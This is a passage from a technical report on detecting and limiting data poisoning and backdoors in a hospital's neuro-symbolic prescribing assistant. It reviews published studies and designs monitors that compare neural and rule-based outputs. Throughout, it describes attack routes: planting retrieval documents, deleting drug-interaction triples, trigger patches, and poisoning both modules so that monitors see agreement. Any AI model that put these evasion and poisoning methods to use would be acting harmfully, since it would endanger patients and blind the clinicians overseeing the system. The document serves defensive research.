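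share of attacks caught − share of honest batches flagged ≤ TV

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distributions of attack batches and honest batches differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If TV were 0.03, no check that flagged 1% of honest batches could catch more than 4% of attacks.

The inequality is sound, but it limits a defender only if TV is close to 0, and the evidence for that is mixed. Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier to tell attacks from honest uploads, and it perfectly separated attacks from batches of real documents in their natural positions. It did no better than chance only against honest batches they had moved to the same region of the embedding space as the attacks. With those batches included, it caught 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. It is unknown how often a real hospital receives honest uploads that resemble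 attacks in this way. The classifier's failure also doesn't prove that TV is small, because a better classifier might succeed.

Pathak and Sharma claim in their abstract that no admission-time defence stops the attack, but their proof is narrower. It does not cover reading a document's text, finding out who submitted it or comparing its claims with a trusted knowledge base, all of which a hospital can also do. Reading the text may not be enough, since a perplexity filter flagged none of the fluent attack documents. Pathak and Sharma accept that checking sources could work but did not test it. They also studied documents, not triples. The limit mainly concerns the assistant's text store, because a rule engine that looks up an exact triple has no list of ten search results for an attacker to fill.

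They propose watching how people use new documents after admission. Legitimate new documents usually turn up for many different questions, whereas the planted ones turned up for only one. A detector based on this difference caught every attack in their test at a 1% false-alarm rate. They acknowledge that it could fail if the attacker waited until the documents were no longer new, chose a popular question or sent fake queries. In a hospital, it might also flag legitimate leaflets about rare drugs, which few doctors ask about.

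The hospital should therefore review related changes together. If four pharmacists each check a quarter of an update, they may all miss that ten new documents from unfamiliar publishers support the same claim about warfarin. Pathak and Sharma found the same weakness in data stores divided among several computers, where each computer checked only its own share.

### Second sources and human reviewers

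A second source helps with checking facts that contradict nothing in the graph, like the ibuprofen triple. But Kekatos and colleagues warn against treating a lack of support as evidence that a claim is false. A newly discovered interaction may have only one source for months. The hospital could provisionally use a warning about such an interaction while it looks for another source, but withhold an unsupported claim that two drugs are suitable together, because a missing warning is usually worse than an unnecessary one.

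Kekatos and colleagues also describe truth discovery, a family of methods that estimate the reliability of sources and the truth of claims at the same time. A source gains weight when other sources agree with it, and its claims then count for more. These methods work badly when sources have copied one another, so the hospital needs provenance records to be able to count five websites that repeat one press release as a single source.

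Comparing answers from several language models does not solve this problem if they are all given the same documents. TriShieldRAG compared answers from three models from different companies. In some tests, their agreement reached 0.96 out of 1 while the attack succeeded almost 99% of the time.

A language model can still help by comparing passages with one another. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) added such a check to a search system, which cut an adapting attacker's success rate from 32% to 15%. It took 16 to 19 seconds per query, which is too slow for a doctor placing an order. Running a similar check once on each new entry overnight would be more practical, although the study didn't test that.

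Pharmacists can review more entries if the software shows why each one passed or failed. *Evidence-Carrying Validation for Knowledge Graphs* (2026) presents a SHACL validator that does this with modest extra computing time. For the ibuprofen triple, the validator's evidence and the reasoner's result would together show that both items are drugs and that the graph records no interaction between them. A pharmacist would see at once that the triple had passed only because information was missing.

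### Using each store to check the other

In *Linked Open Data Validity* (Alam, Biswas and colleagues, 2019), one team proposes using reliable structured data to validate facts extracted from text, and reliable text to validate structured data. The team tried matching place names in old travel writing about Italy with two public geographic databases. The demonstration was small, but the same idea applies to a hospital's two stores.

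Software can use the knowledge base to find suspicious training examples. It can look up every drug name in an old note and flag the example if the paired list of medicines leaves one out. It can also flag prescriptions that break an interaction rule without a recorded reason. These checks would also find many honest mistakes, such as drugs that a patient had stopped taking.

Even a rough check makes human review much more efficient. In the earlier example with 250 poisoned notes, reading 1,000 notes at random gave a 71% chance of finding at least one. Suppose the software flags 2,000 notes, including 200 of the poisoned ones. Reading 20 flagged notes at random gives a chance of 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The gain disappears if the attacker changes the notes so that text and labels agree.

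Trusted cases can also expose a false fact. The hospital could set aside several hundred past cases that pharmacists decided by hand, and run them through the system with and without each proposed change to the graph. If pharmacists repeatedly refused ibuprofen to patients on warfarin, a claim that the two drugs are suitable together would conflict with those decisions. This test can't check claims about drugs that don't appear in the cases.

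Either check works only if the attacker could not have influenced one of the two things being compared. Cases that software generated from the graph would repeat the graph's errors, so they can't serve as trusted cases. The hospital must store the trusted cases separately and keep them out of training. Because these checks run before an item is used, the hospital still needs to compare the two modules' outputs on live patients.

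### Testing a rule by its consequences

A new rule can pass the format, constraint and consistency tests and still do harm, because its effect depends on the facts and rules already in place. The most informative test is to list the conclusions it adds and removes. Let C(K) be the set of warnings that knowledge base K produces for a fixed collection of test orders, and let r be the new rule. Then

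added = warnings in C(K + r) but not in C(K)

removed = warnings in C(K) but not in C(K + r)

Prescribing rules often have exceptions, and an exception can cancel a conclusion that held before. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. In ordinary logic, a new statement can only add conclusions, so nothing would ever appear under "removed".

Suppose someone proposes this rule: "Do not show an interaction warning if the patient has taken both drugs together before." The rule contains no false fact, and it sounds sensible because doctors dislike repeated warnings. In this invented example, the hospital runs 2,000 past orders with and without the rule and finds that it adds no warnings and removes 42, of which 9 concern warfarin and aspirin. In several of those 9 cases, the patient had taken the two together for only a few days, years earlier. A pharmacist can see the danger much more easily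 in the list of removed warnings than in the wording of the rule.

Past orders don't cover every situation, so the hospital should add artificial ones. 150 drugs form only 11,175 pairs, so software could quickly test an order for each pair. The artificial patients should also vary in age, other illnesses and how long they have taken each drug. An artificial patient who had started amiodarone under its new code more than a year earlier would have exposed the broken alert in Boston. If a rule has a condition that no test order meets, the hospital should write an order that meets it before approving the rule. Otherwise an attacker could hide a harmful exception behind a rare condition, which would work much like the trigger of a backdoor.

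Rules that arrive together need to be tested together as well as separately. One new rule might classify low-dose aspirin as a supplement, and another might skip interaction checks for supplements. Together they would remove the warning about taking aspirin with warfarin, though neither would do so alone.

Listing the consequences also helps when software turns a written policy into a formal rule. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a logic program's guarantee applies to the formula it receives, not to the sentence a person wrote. A reasoner may therefore find a mistranslated rule consistent. A pharmacist who can't read the formula can still recognise from the list that a patient on warfarin should have received a warning.

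## Comparing the neural and symbolic modules to detect poisoning

Some poisoned entries will pass every admission check, and a hospital may buy a network that already contains a backdoor. The hospital can still look for signs of both while the assistant is in use by comparing the two modules' outputs for the same patient. This works if an attacker has corrupted only one module, but it can't detect an error that both modules share.

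### What a monitor can compare

The simplest monitor compares the two modules' final answers. Suppose the hospital also trains the network on old orders to predict whether an order will produce a warning. If someone then deletes the triple linking warfarin to aspirin, the rule engine will stop warning about the pair, but the network will still predict a warning, so their answers will differ on the next order that combines the two drugs.

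The assistant's ordinary warnings are also disagreements between the modules, because the network has proposed a drug that a rule forbids. But these warnings occur every day for reasons unrelated to poisoning, so a single warning is weak evidence of it.

Intermediate concepts give a more precise signal. In the assistant, these are the facts the network reads from a note, such as which drugs the patient takes, and software can compare them with the pharmacy's dispensing records. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs* (2025) describes a similar test for image classifiers. The test compares the concepts detected in an image with those that usually accompany the network's chosen label, and uses mismatches to find attacked images and ordinary mistakes.

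In a system that uses RAG, software can ask the language model the same question with and without the retrieved triples. A changed answer means the graph conflicts with what the model learned in training. Most of these conflicts will be harmless, because retrieval is meant to supply newer facts, but a sudden cluster of them around one drug is worth investigating.

### The probability of forbidden outcomes

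A network that gives a drug a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 may produce the same final answer. A finer measure adds up all the probability that the network gives to outcomes the rules forbid. Let z be one way of marking every concept true or false, and let pᵢ be the network's probability that concept i is true. The violation probability is

V = sum of P(z) over every z that breaks the rules

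If the software treats the concepts as independent, P(z) is the product of pᵢ for each concept that is true in z and 1 − pᵢ for each that is false.

A closely related quantity is the semantic loss, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*:

semantic loss = −ln(1 − V)

Here 1 − V is the probability that the rules are satisfied. The loss is 0 when the network assigns zero probability to forbidden outcomes, and it grows without limit as V approaches 1. It was designed as a training penalty, but a monitor can also compute it for a trained network.

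In a hypothetical example, the network gives a probability of 0.9 to "prescribe warfarin" and 0.8 to "patient takes aspirin", and a rule forbids the combination.

| Prescribe warfarin | Patient takes aspirin | Probability | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | Forbids |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | Allows |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | Allows |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | Allows |

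The violation probability is 0.72, and the semantic loss is −ln 0.28, or about 1.27.

Assuming independence introduces little error here, because the probability of both concepts must lie between 0.7 and 0.8 however they are related. If the network had given each concept a probability of 0.5, the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so the calculated 0.25 could be off by as much as 0.25. The measure is therefore most reliable when the network is confident.

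V is better than the loss for tracking averages because a few extreme cases can dominate an average of losses. For example, a single case with V = 0.999 has a loss of 6.9, more than five times that of the warfarin case.

Rewriting a rule without changing its meaning leaves the semantic loss the same, so tidying up the rule base cannot create a false trend. Making the rules stricter can raise the loss but never lower it, so measured disagreement may rise when the hospital adds a new interaction, even if the network has not changed. Rerunning a fixed set of past cases after every release would give the monitor a new baseline.

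This measure is less reliable if the hospital penalized rule violations during training. The network has then already learned to keep violations low, and it may have done so by misreading its input, as in the earlier example where it learned to read warfarin as a vitamin. The hospital could keep the test fairer by leaving a few rules out of training and using them only for monitoring.

### How a logic layer can hide disagreement

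In a system with built-in logic, the output already obeys the rules, so comparing it with the rules cannot reveal poisoning. The monitor has to check what the network produced before the logic acted on it.

As a formula, DeepProbLog's sum for an output y is

P(y) = sum of P(z) over every z from which the rules derive y

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the language, illustrates it with a game in which a player flips two coins and draws a ball. The player wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads. The network gives heads a probability of 0.9 for the first coin and 0.2 for the second, and a red ball has a probability of 0.5. The player loses only if both coins show tails and the ball isn't red, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04, so the probability of winning is 0.96.

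Listing every combination would take too long in a large program. DeepProbLog instead turns the question into a logical formula, then compiles it into a circuit of additions and multiplications. The same circuit shows how strongly the answer depends on each reading. In the game, a small change in the first coin's probability affects the result eight times as much as the same change in the second coin's. A hospital could use these figures to tell a pharmacist which reading of a note to verify first.

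No probability disappears in the game, since winning and losing add up to 1. Other designs delete the forbidden outcomes and rescale the rest. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) describe a general version in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*:

p(y) = q(y) × c(y) / Z

Here q(y) is the probability before the rules apply, c(y) is 1 if the rules allow y and 0 otherwise, and Z is the total probability of the allowed outcomes. Dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. The table shows an invented case in which a rule excludes warfarin because the patient takes aspirin.

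| Prescription | Before the rules | Rule | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 0.970 | Forbids | 0 |
| Drug B | 0.029 | Allows | 0.967 |
| Drug C | 0.001 | Allows | 0.033 |

The doctor sees drug B recommended with 97% probability, although the network gave it only 3%. The monitor should therefore log the excluded probability, 1 − Z, which is 0.97 here. This advice is inferred from the formula, since Ahmed and colleagues designed the layer to make outputs consistent, not to detect attacks.

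One of the tasks Corallo and colleagues used to test backdoors also rescales over the permitted classes. They found that inside their networks, images with the trigger formed a separate cluster even when only 1% of the training examples were poisoned. The cluster appeared whether or not the logic let the attack succeed. A hospital that monitored only the final outputs could therefore keep a poisoned network in service for months, then activate the backdoor by relaxing the rule that had been blocking it.

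Researchers are still developing layers that guarantee compliance. *Casper* (2026) aims for one that handles large problems and needs only a list of the rules to set up. As these layers become easier to install, more systems will need to log their uncorrected output.

### Earlier defences that combined learning with rules

Using rules to expose attacks on a neural network predates current work on poisoning. In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) combined a road-sign classifier with simpler detectors of shape and content. One rule was that a stop sign must be an octagon. If the classifier reported a stop sign but the shape detector found a rectangle, the software weighted each result by how reliable that model had been on normal and attacked images.

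When attackers physically altered the signs, the ordinary classifier was right 5% of the time and the combined system 87.5%. Every score in this test is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests that the test used only about 40 images. The gain was smaller against changes spread across all the pixels, with accuracy rising from 3.6% to 26.1% at the largest change tested. In these tests, the attacker designed the changes to fool the main classifier, not the detectors around it.

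Their theory shows why that matters. In a simplified case with n detectors of each of two kinds, where α is the rate at which a detector correctly supports an answer and ε the rate at which it does so wrongly, they prove that

accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

If α − ε is 0.5, the guaranteed accuracy is 39% with one detector of each kind and 92% with five of each. But the proof assumes the models make independent errors. Five detectors trained on the same poisoned images could fail together, so a hospital gains little from adding checks trained on the same notes as its main network.

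Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) built a similar system in *CARE*, using rules with learned weights. Exact calculation with such rules quickly becomes too slow, so they trained a graph neural network to approximate it. This made the method practical, but the checker now relies on another trained model, which an attacker could also poison.

Attackers who know a system's rules can try to craft inputs that satisfy them. Sheatsley (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, tested attacks on network intrusion and phishing detectors and found that up to 82% of the inputs produced by standard attack methods violated domain constraints. Attackers could adapt by satisfying the constraints, but this made a successful attack much harder to build. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, rejected inputs whose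 predicted labels contradicted one another and found that this worked best when the attacker did not know the rules.

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) studied robot controllers that write a plan before acting, with a monitor that checked whether the plan and the action matched. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the monitor caught every attack that swapped one object for another in the plan, but only 6.7% of attacks designed to stay consistent, so it flagged the consistent attacks less often than it flagged normal behaviour.

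These studies concern altered inputs rather than poisoned training data or knowledge bases, but their lesson about adaptation probably still applies. Drug interactions are public knowledge, so an attacker can usually predict which false outputs would break a rule and choose one that doesn't.

### A knowledge graph that screens a poisoned medical model

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) reports the closest published test to the assistant's situation. The researchers poisoned language models with invented medical articles and then used a knowledge graph to screen the models' output.

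The researchers put the articles into The Pile, a large public collection of training text. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens made a 4-billion-parameter model significantly more likely to produce harmful medical text, as judged by human reviewers. That model trained on about 105 billion tokens, so the attack needed roughly 1 million poisoned tokens, or about 1,700 articles of average length. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a later review, reports a 4.8% rise in harmful completions.

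The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests, including several sets of medical exam questions, probably because the exams cover many topics and the false articles concerned a limited set of medical terms. Names of particular medicines were among the rarest medical terms the team counted in The Pile. This is a problem for a prescribing assistant, because the training data contains few true articles to offset a false one about a rarely mentioned drug.

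The researchers tried to repair the model by instructing it to follow the best medical evidence, giving it a relevant abstract from a collection of 23 million, and fine-tuning it on 16,407 medical questions and answers, but none of these significantly reduced the harm. The retrieval test suggests that giving a model true text may not override false information it learned in training. But the test was small, and the model had no training in following instructions or using supplied text, so current assistants may do better. In the *RAG Safety* experiments, by contrast, planted triples often changed the models' answers. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model will favour retrieved facts over what it learned in training, or the reverse, when the two conflict.

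The screen checks the finished text. GPT-4 first extracts triples from a passage. The software then uses embeddings to match each triple's entities and relation to a graph of 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 triples, and flags claims that the graph doesn't support. It handles negation separately because embeddings tended to match "does not treat" with "treats". According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, the screen runs in nearly real time on ordinary consumer hardware and works with any language model.

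Alber and colleagues report that it caught 91.9% of harmful passages (recall), with an F1 of 85.7%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged passages that were harmful. The paper's supplement gives the precision as 80.3%. The later review gives 81.3%, but that would produce an F1 of 86.3%. The supplement lists 81.3% as the recall for single triples, so the review's figure is probably a copying error.

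The supplement also gives the overall accuracy, 78.1%, from which the false-alarm rate can be calculated. Out of every 1,000 test passages, about 715 must have been harmful, and the screen caught 657 of them. It also flagged about 161 of the 285 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 56%. Because most of the test passages were harmful, a screen that flagged everything would have scored an F1 of 83%. The headline result is accurate, but it is little evidence of how the screen would perform in a hospital where nearly all answers are harmless.

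When the team tested the matching software on triples taken directly from the graph and on shuffled, false versions of them, F1 rose to 99.3%. Most of the errors therefore came from extracting triples from free text or from facts missing in the graph. The medication assistant avoids some of the extraction errors because its network outputs its proposed drug and dose in fixed fields.

### False alarms when poisoning is rare

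Suppose the assistant gives 100,000 answers and 100 of them are harmful. A screen with the recall that Alber and colleagues measured would catch about 92 of the harmful answers. The table shows how the value of an alarm depends on the false-alarm rate. The published figures imply the 56% rate, while the 5% and 0.1% rates are invented.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
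|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | about 56,000 | 92 | 0.16% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 92 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 92 | 48% |

Even at 5%, more than 98 of every 100 alarms would be false, but the screen could still be useful. A pharmacist would review about 55 alarms for each harmful answer found, which would take under two hours at two minutes per alarm. Many hospitals would consider that worthwhile to prevent a serious injury. Keeping the pharmacist's attention is the harder problem, as it is with admission tests.

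A second test can help if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose software compares every alarm with the patient's dispensing record, and this keeps 90% of the real alarms but only 5% of the false ones. About 83 real alarms and 250 false ones would remain, so a quarter of them would be real, but the system would miss nine more cases.

The choice of threshold also affects whether the monitor can detect poisoning. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) used percentile thresholds in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*. They scored a model's answers with their own graph-based checker, FAITH, and withheld or revised the lowest-scoring share, from 5% to 50%. Withholding answers based on FAITH scores improved the accuracy of the remaining answers more than withholding them based on the model's own uncertainty. A percentile threshold gives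 the hospital a predictable workload, but it flags the same share of answers whether or not an attack is under way. To detect poisoning, the hospital needs a fixed cut-off, set on cases that pharmacists have checked, so that the number of alarms can rise during an attack.

The cut-off can differ between rules. A conflict involving warfarin might go to a pharmacist when V exceeds 0.2, and one involving a mild skin cream only when it exceeds 0.9.

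### Gaps in the graph

A screen that checks claims against a knowledge graph can flag a true claim because the graph lacks it. Alber and colleagues found this when they replaced their graph with UMLS, a large collection of linked medical vocabularies from the US National Institutes of Health. UMLS covered only about 11% of the true, harmless relations in their test, and it had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. Recall rose to 94.5%, but mainly because the screen flagged almost everything. The published figures imply that it flagged about 92% of harmless passages.

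Zhou and colleagues had more success with a 2025 version of UMLS, which contains 23 million relationships. FAITH finds the shortest path between two entities, which don't have to be directly linked, and scores how well the relations along the path match the claim. It gives lower scores to paths through very general concepts. When 20 clinicians rated a sample of answers, FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with theirs, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

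FAITH was less accurate on individual claims. Clinicians marked the worst claim in each flawed answer, and FAITH identified those claims with 65% precision and 59% recall. But in 84% of these answers, the marked claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring ones. FAITH is therefore useful for directing a reviewer's attention, but too unreliable to block a prescription by itself.

FAITH labels a claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score if the graph lacks one of the claim's entities. This avoids many false alarms, but it would also let an attacker hide false claims about drugs the graph doesn't cover. It is better to report each claim as supported, contradicted or not covered, and to count all three. A sudden rise in "not covered" claims about a common drug could mean that someone has deleted the drug's triples.

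Errors in the graph also harm the checker. Zhou and colleagues found that performance fell when they deleted 20% of the graph's entities or added 20% false links at random. They did not test links chosen to protect a particular false claim, which is what an attacker would add.

### Trends by drug and source

Counting alarms in groups can reveal an attack that no single alarm would prove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitor normally flags 5% of answers, and that a poisoned network adds 40 alarms a week, all about warfarin. If the system gives 100,000 answers a week, the monitor normally raises about 5,000 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 69, so 40 more would not stand out. But if 2,000 of those answers concern warfarin, about 100 of them would normally be flagged, with a standard deviation of about 10. An increase of 40 is then about four standard deviations, which is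 very unlikely to be chance.

The number of alarms varies more in practice than this calculation assumes, because one ward or one copied note can produce many at once. Among 150 drugs, three or four would also show an increase of two standard deviations by chance in an ordinary week. The hospital could avoid investigating most of these false trends by requiring a larger increase, or one that lasts for two weeks.

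The hospital can also use the provenance records to group conflicts by publisher, extraction run or model version. If most of the new conflicts involve triples from one extraction run, the hospital can start by investigating that run. If it suspects a backdoor, it can use software to look for a phrase that is common in the flagged notes and rare elsewhere.

A fall in disagreement matters as much as a rise, because deleting an interaction triple removes warnings, so the rule engine will seem to agree with the network more often. The monitor should compare each week with a fixed baseline as well as with the week before. Otherwise an attacker could add false entries slowly enough for each week to look normal.

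### Deciding which module is wrong

A disagreement doesn't show which side is at fault. The network may have misread the note, or the graph may contain a false fact. Both may also be right, as when a specialist deliberately prescribes two interacting drugs and plans to monitor the patient closely.

The hospital needs a third source, which depends on the fact in dispute. A dispensing record, a blood test or the patient can answer whether this patient takes warfarin. Whether warfarin interacts with aspirin is a general question, so the hospital needs a drug reference that neither store used. *CuraView* (2026) points out that well-known medical models such as Med-PaLM 2 provide no way to check their text against the patient's own record, so the hospital would have to build that comparison itself.

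The third source must also be independent. A second language model is convenient, but *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) warns that checkers built on language models can introduce errors. Shared origins are also easy to miss. For example, the graph that Alber and colleagues used came from articles in PubMed, the US database of medical research, which also supplied most of the medical material in The Pile. A false article in PubMed could therefore reach both the model and the graph used to screen it.

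An accurate third source can outweigh past experience. Suppose that in earlier conflicts the network was wrong 80% of the time and the graph 20%. In a new conflict, a dispensing record that is right 95% of the time supports the network. The odds that the network is right are then 0.2 × 0.95 to 0.8 × 0.05, or 19 to 4, which is a probability of about 83%. Software that always accepted the graph's answer would probably get this case wrong. It would also give attackers a good reason to target the graph.

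Recent changes offer a second line of evidence. Because the hospital keeps signed copies of earlier releases, it can rerun the disputed case with each module's current and previous version. In this invented result, the conflict appears only with the new graph:

| | This month's graph | Last month's graph |
|---|---|---|
| This month's network | Conflict | No conflict |
| Last month's network | Conflict | No conflict |

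The test identifies the change that started the conflict, but that change may be a correction. If the vendor has just added a newly discovered interaction, the graph is right and the network is out of date. The investigator still has to read the new triple's source and find out who approved the triple. The test also cannot identify a poisoned entry that was already in last month's release.

Examining the graph first usually makes sense because it is quicker to check. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) notes that each fact in a medical knowledge graph can be traced to its source. The network's weights cannot be traced this way, so an investigator can instead test the network by removing one phrase at a time from the disputed note and checking whether the reading changes. If removing a harmless stock phrase changes whether the network recognises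 warfarin, the network probably has a backdoor, and the next step is to search the training set for that phrase.

All this depends on what the monitor saved at the time of the alarm. Kekatos and colleagues found that automated fact-checkers generally don't record which document settled a question or what would have changed the verdict. For each alarm, the hospital should save the network's probabilities before any rule acted on them, the rules and triples involved, the release manifest number, and the smallest change that would have removed the conflict. In the warfarin case, that change might be deleting a single triple, so the investigator would know which entry to check.

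## When the two modules agree and are both wrong

Comparing the two modules cannot reveal an error when both give the same wrong answer. An attacker can cause this by altering only the training data, so that the network misreads its input in a way that is consistent with the rules. It can also happen without an attack, if the network has learned the wrong meaning for a concept or if the knowledge base and the training data contain the same false fact.

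### A poisoned network under sound rules

Corallo and colleagues tested how much correct rules protect a poisoned network. They trained pairs of models, and the two models in each pair had the same training images, training method and image-reading layers. In one model, another network layer chose the answer. In the other, DeepProbLog calculated the answer from the network's readings and a set of rules. The attacker changed 10% of the training images and their labels but could not alter the rules.

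In two of the four tasks, addition and multiplication, the network read one handwritten digit, and the rules combined it with a second number that the program received directly. In the clothing task, the network identified a garment, and the rules allowed only garments that suited the season of a second item and belonged on a different part of the body. In the driving task, the network looked for 21 features of a simulated street scene, and the rules derived which of four actions the car should take. The second number and the second item are context, which here means information the attacker can't change.

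The trigger was a small patch (the BadNet attack), a slight warping of the image (WaNet), a faint reflection (ReFool) or a change to the image's frequency components (FTrojan). The table shows BadNet's success rates on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over five runs. The last column gives an upper limit that the researchers calculated from the rules.

| Task | Answer the attacker wanted | Network alone | Network with logic | Ceiling |
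|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0, 9 or 13 | 0.998–0.999 | 0.079–0.101 | 0.100–0.105 |
| Multiplication | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Multiplication | 1, 24 or 81 | 0.801–0.807 | 0.073–0.100 | 0.100–0.103 |
| Multiplication | 13 | 0.599 | 0 | 0 |
| Clothing | Bag or trousers | 0.999 | 0.815–0.816 | 0.810–0.812 |
| Clothing | Ankle boot or T-shirt | 0.994–0.999 | 0.567–0.588 | 0.566–0.605 |
| Driving | Forward, stop or no action | 0.979–0.996 | 0.973–0.993 | 1 |
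| Driving | Forward and stop together | 0.997 | 0 | 0 |

On addition, the logic cut the success rate from about 1.00 to at most 0.10. In driving, it completely blocked the contradictory command "forward and stop". But the rate for "forward" alone fell only from 0.979 to 0.973, because driving forward is a legitimate action and the network only had to misclassify the scene. The car can therefore drive on when it should stop, and kill someone, without breaking any of the program's rules.

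Some of the low scores probably overstate the attacker's success. FTrojan failed to plant a working backdoor in the arithmetic tasks, yet it scored 0.102 for a sum of 9, 0.059 for 13 and 0.010 for 0, even against the network alone. These scores nearly match the shares of digit pairs that add up to 9, 13 and 0. They therefore seem to include cases where the attacker's answer was already correct, although the researchers' definition excludes such cases. This hardly affects the comparison between the two models, but an attacker who scores 0.10 for a sum of 9 may have gained nothing.

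The logic gave much less protection when the attacker would accept any wrong answer. BadNet still succeeded at rates of 0.926 on addition, 0.783 on clothing and 0.957 on driving. On the addition task, the poisoned labels were one higher than the right answers, and the network could produce them by reading a digit as the next one up. Reading a 5 as a 6 makes the sum one too large, but the arithmetic is still valid.

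The exception was multiplication, where the logic lowered BadNet's rate from 0.798 to 0.516 and WaNet's from 0.833 to 0.006. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible products. The arithmetic probably matters too, because if the image shows a 3 and the second number is 4, no misreading of the 3 can change the product from 12 to 13.

The logic did not stop the networks from learning the trigger. The telltale cluster of triggered images formed earlier in the models with logic than in those without, at 1% poisoning, a level at which BadNet had no measurable effect on the answers in the addition task. With BadNet, accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to normal in both kinds of model, so a routine test would probably have found nothing wrong. FTrojan was easier to notice in the clothing task, where it lowered accuracy from about 0.93 to as low as 0.62 for the network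 alone and 0.77 with logic.

### Reachability

The ceiling in the table is what Corallo and colleagues call reachability: the largest share of cases in which the rules let one fixed false perception lead to the attacker's chosen output. For a chosen output t,

R(t) = max over z of [sum over c of π(c) × K(z, c, t)]

Here z is a concept that the network might report, c is the context, and π(c) is the share of test cases with that context. K(z, c, t) is 1 if the rules derive t from z and c, and 0 otherwise. The calculation needs no training and no knowledge of the trigger.

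Three multiplication targets show how it works, assuming that the second number is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9.

- For a product of 0, the attacker needs the network to read every triggered digit as 0. The product is then 0 whatever the second number is, so R = 1.
- For 24, reading the digit as 8 works only when the second number is 3. Reading it as 3, 4 or 6 also works for one second number each, and no other reading works at all, so R = 0.1.
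- For 13, no two digits have that product, so R = 0.

The ceiling also depends on how often each kind of second item appears. Only four of the ten kinds are compatible with a T-shirt, which would give a ceiling of 0.4 if all kinds were equally common. But those four made up about 60% of the test cases, so the ceiling was 0.605, and BadNet reached 0.588. For bags, BadNet scored 0.816 against a ceiling of 0.812, a difference small enough to be noise.

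The ceiling assumes that the trigger always induces the same concept, but the researchers' breakdown of the attack on 24 suggests that it did not always do so. The attack worked in 14% of cases where the second number was 3, 33% where it was 4, 37% where it was 6 and 14% where it was 8. The trigger apparently made the network read some images as 8 and others as 6, 4 or 3. The overall rate still stayed near 0.1 because the network did not receive the second number as input, so its misreadings could not depend on that number. A random mixture of misreadings can't do better on average than the best single one.

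The bound could therefore fail if the misreading depended on the context. An attacker who had planted a different trigger for each digit, and could see the second number before choosing a trigger, could produce a sum of 9 every time instead of one time in ten. Corallo and colleagues did not test such an attacker, but a hospital should consider one, since anyone who can write in a patient's notes can often see what else the patient takes.

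In the driving task, the network supplies every fact the rules use, so no context limits the attacker. Reachability is then 1 if any combination of features produces the chosen output and 0 if none does. The researchers suggest adding trusted context to such tasks. In the medication assistant, this could be the pharmacy's dispensing record.

### When the attacker can also change the rules

Reachability depends on the rules, which the attacker could not change in these experiments. Someone who could write to both the knowledge base and the training data might raise a ceiling and then use a poisoned network to reach it. This is an inference from the formula, since the researchers did not test a combined attack.

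To make "forward and stop" reachable, an attacker would have to change two rules. One published rule rejects any scene that contains both a reason to go and a reason to stop. Deleting it would not be enough, because the rule for "forward" requires that there be no reason to stop, while the rule for "stop" requires one. If the attacker also removed the "forward" rule's condition, a scene with a green light, a red light and no obstacle would produce both actions, and reachability would rise from 0 to 1.

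The attacker would probably do better to change the rules before training. While a target is unreachable under the rules, DeepProbLog gives it a probability of 0 whatever the network reads, so training doesn't favor one misreading over another. A hospital should therefore check the copy of the rules that its training software uses, as well as the live copy.

The medication assistant is a simpler case, shown here with invented numbers. A trigger makes the network overlook warfarin in a note, and the attacker wants no warning when a doctor orders aspirin. The rule engine also reads the dispensing record, which lists warfarin for 70% of the patients who take it, so the trigger alone can suppress the warning for at most 30% of them. Deleting the triple that links warfarin to aspirin raises that limit to 100%, with or without the trigger.

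Deleting the triple is enough to suppress the warning, but poisoning the network as well could hide the deletion. A healthy network that predicts warnings would normally disagree with the other module, which would expose the missing triple to the monitor. A poisoned one would predict no warning, so the two modules would agree.

Before each release, the hospital could calculate reachability for a list of dangerous outputs, such as "no warning" for each high-risk pair of drugs. An unexplained rise in reachability would be a reason to hold the release. This check would catch a harmful edit to the rules even if the network's accuracy had not changed.

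### A test with rules as a training goal

*How Robust Is Neural-Symbolic Model Logic Tensor Networks* (Chiru, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined a different way of joining the modules. Logic Tensor Networks give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the network to make the rules as true as possible. The models had to add two handwritten digits, or find the remainder after dividing one by the other.

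The stealthier attack, which kept the correct labels on the poisoned images, succeeded about 15% of the time on remainders and seldom on addition. When the attacker also changed the labels, the success rate rose to about 75% on remainders but stayed almost the same on addition.

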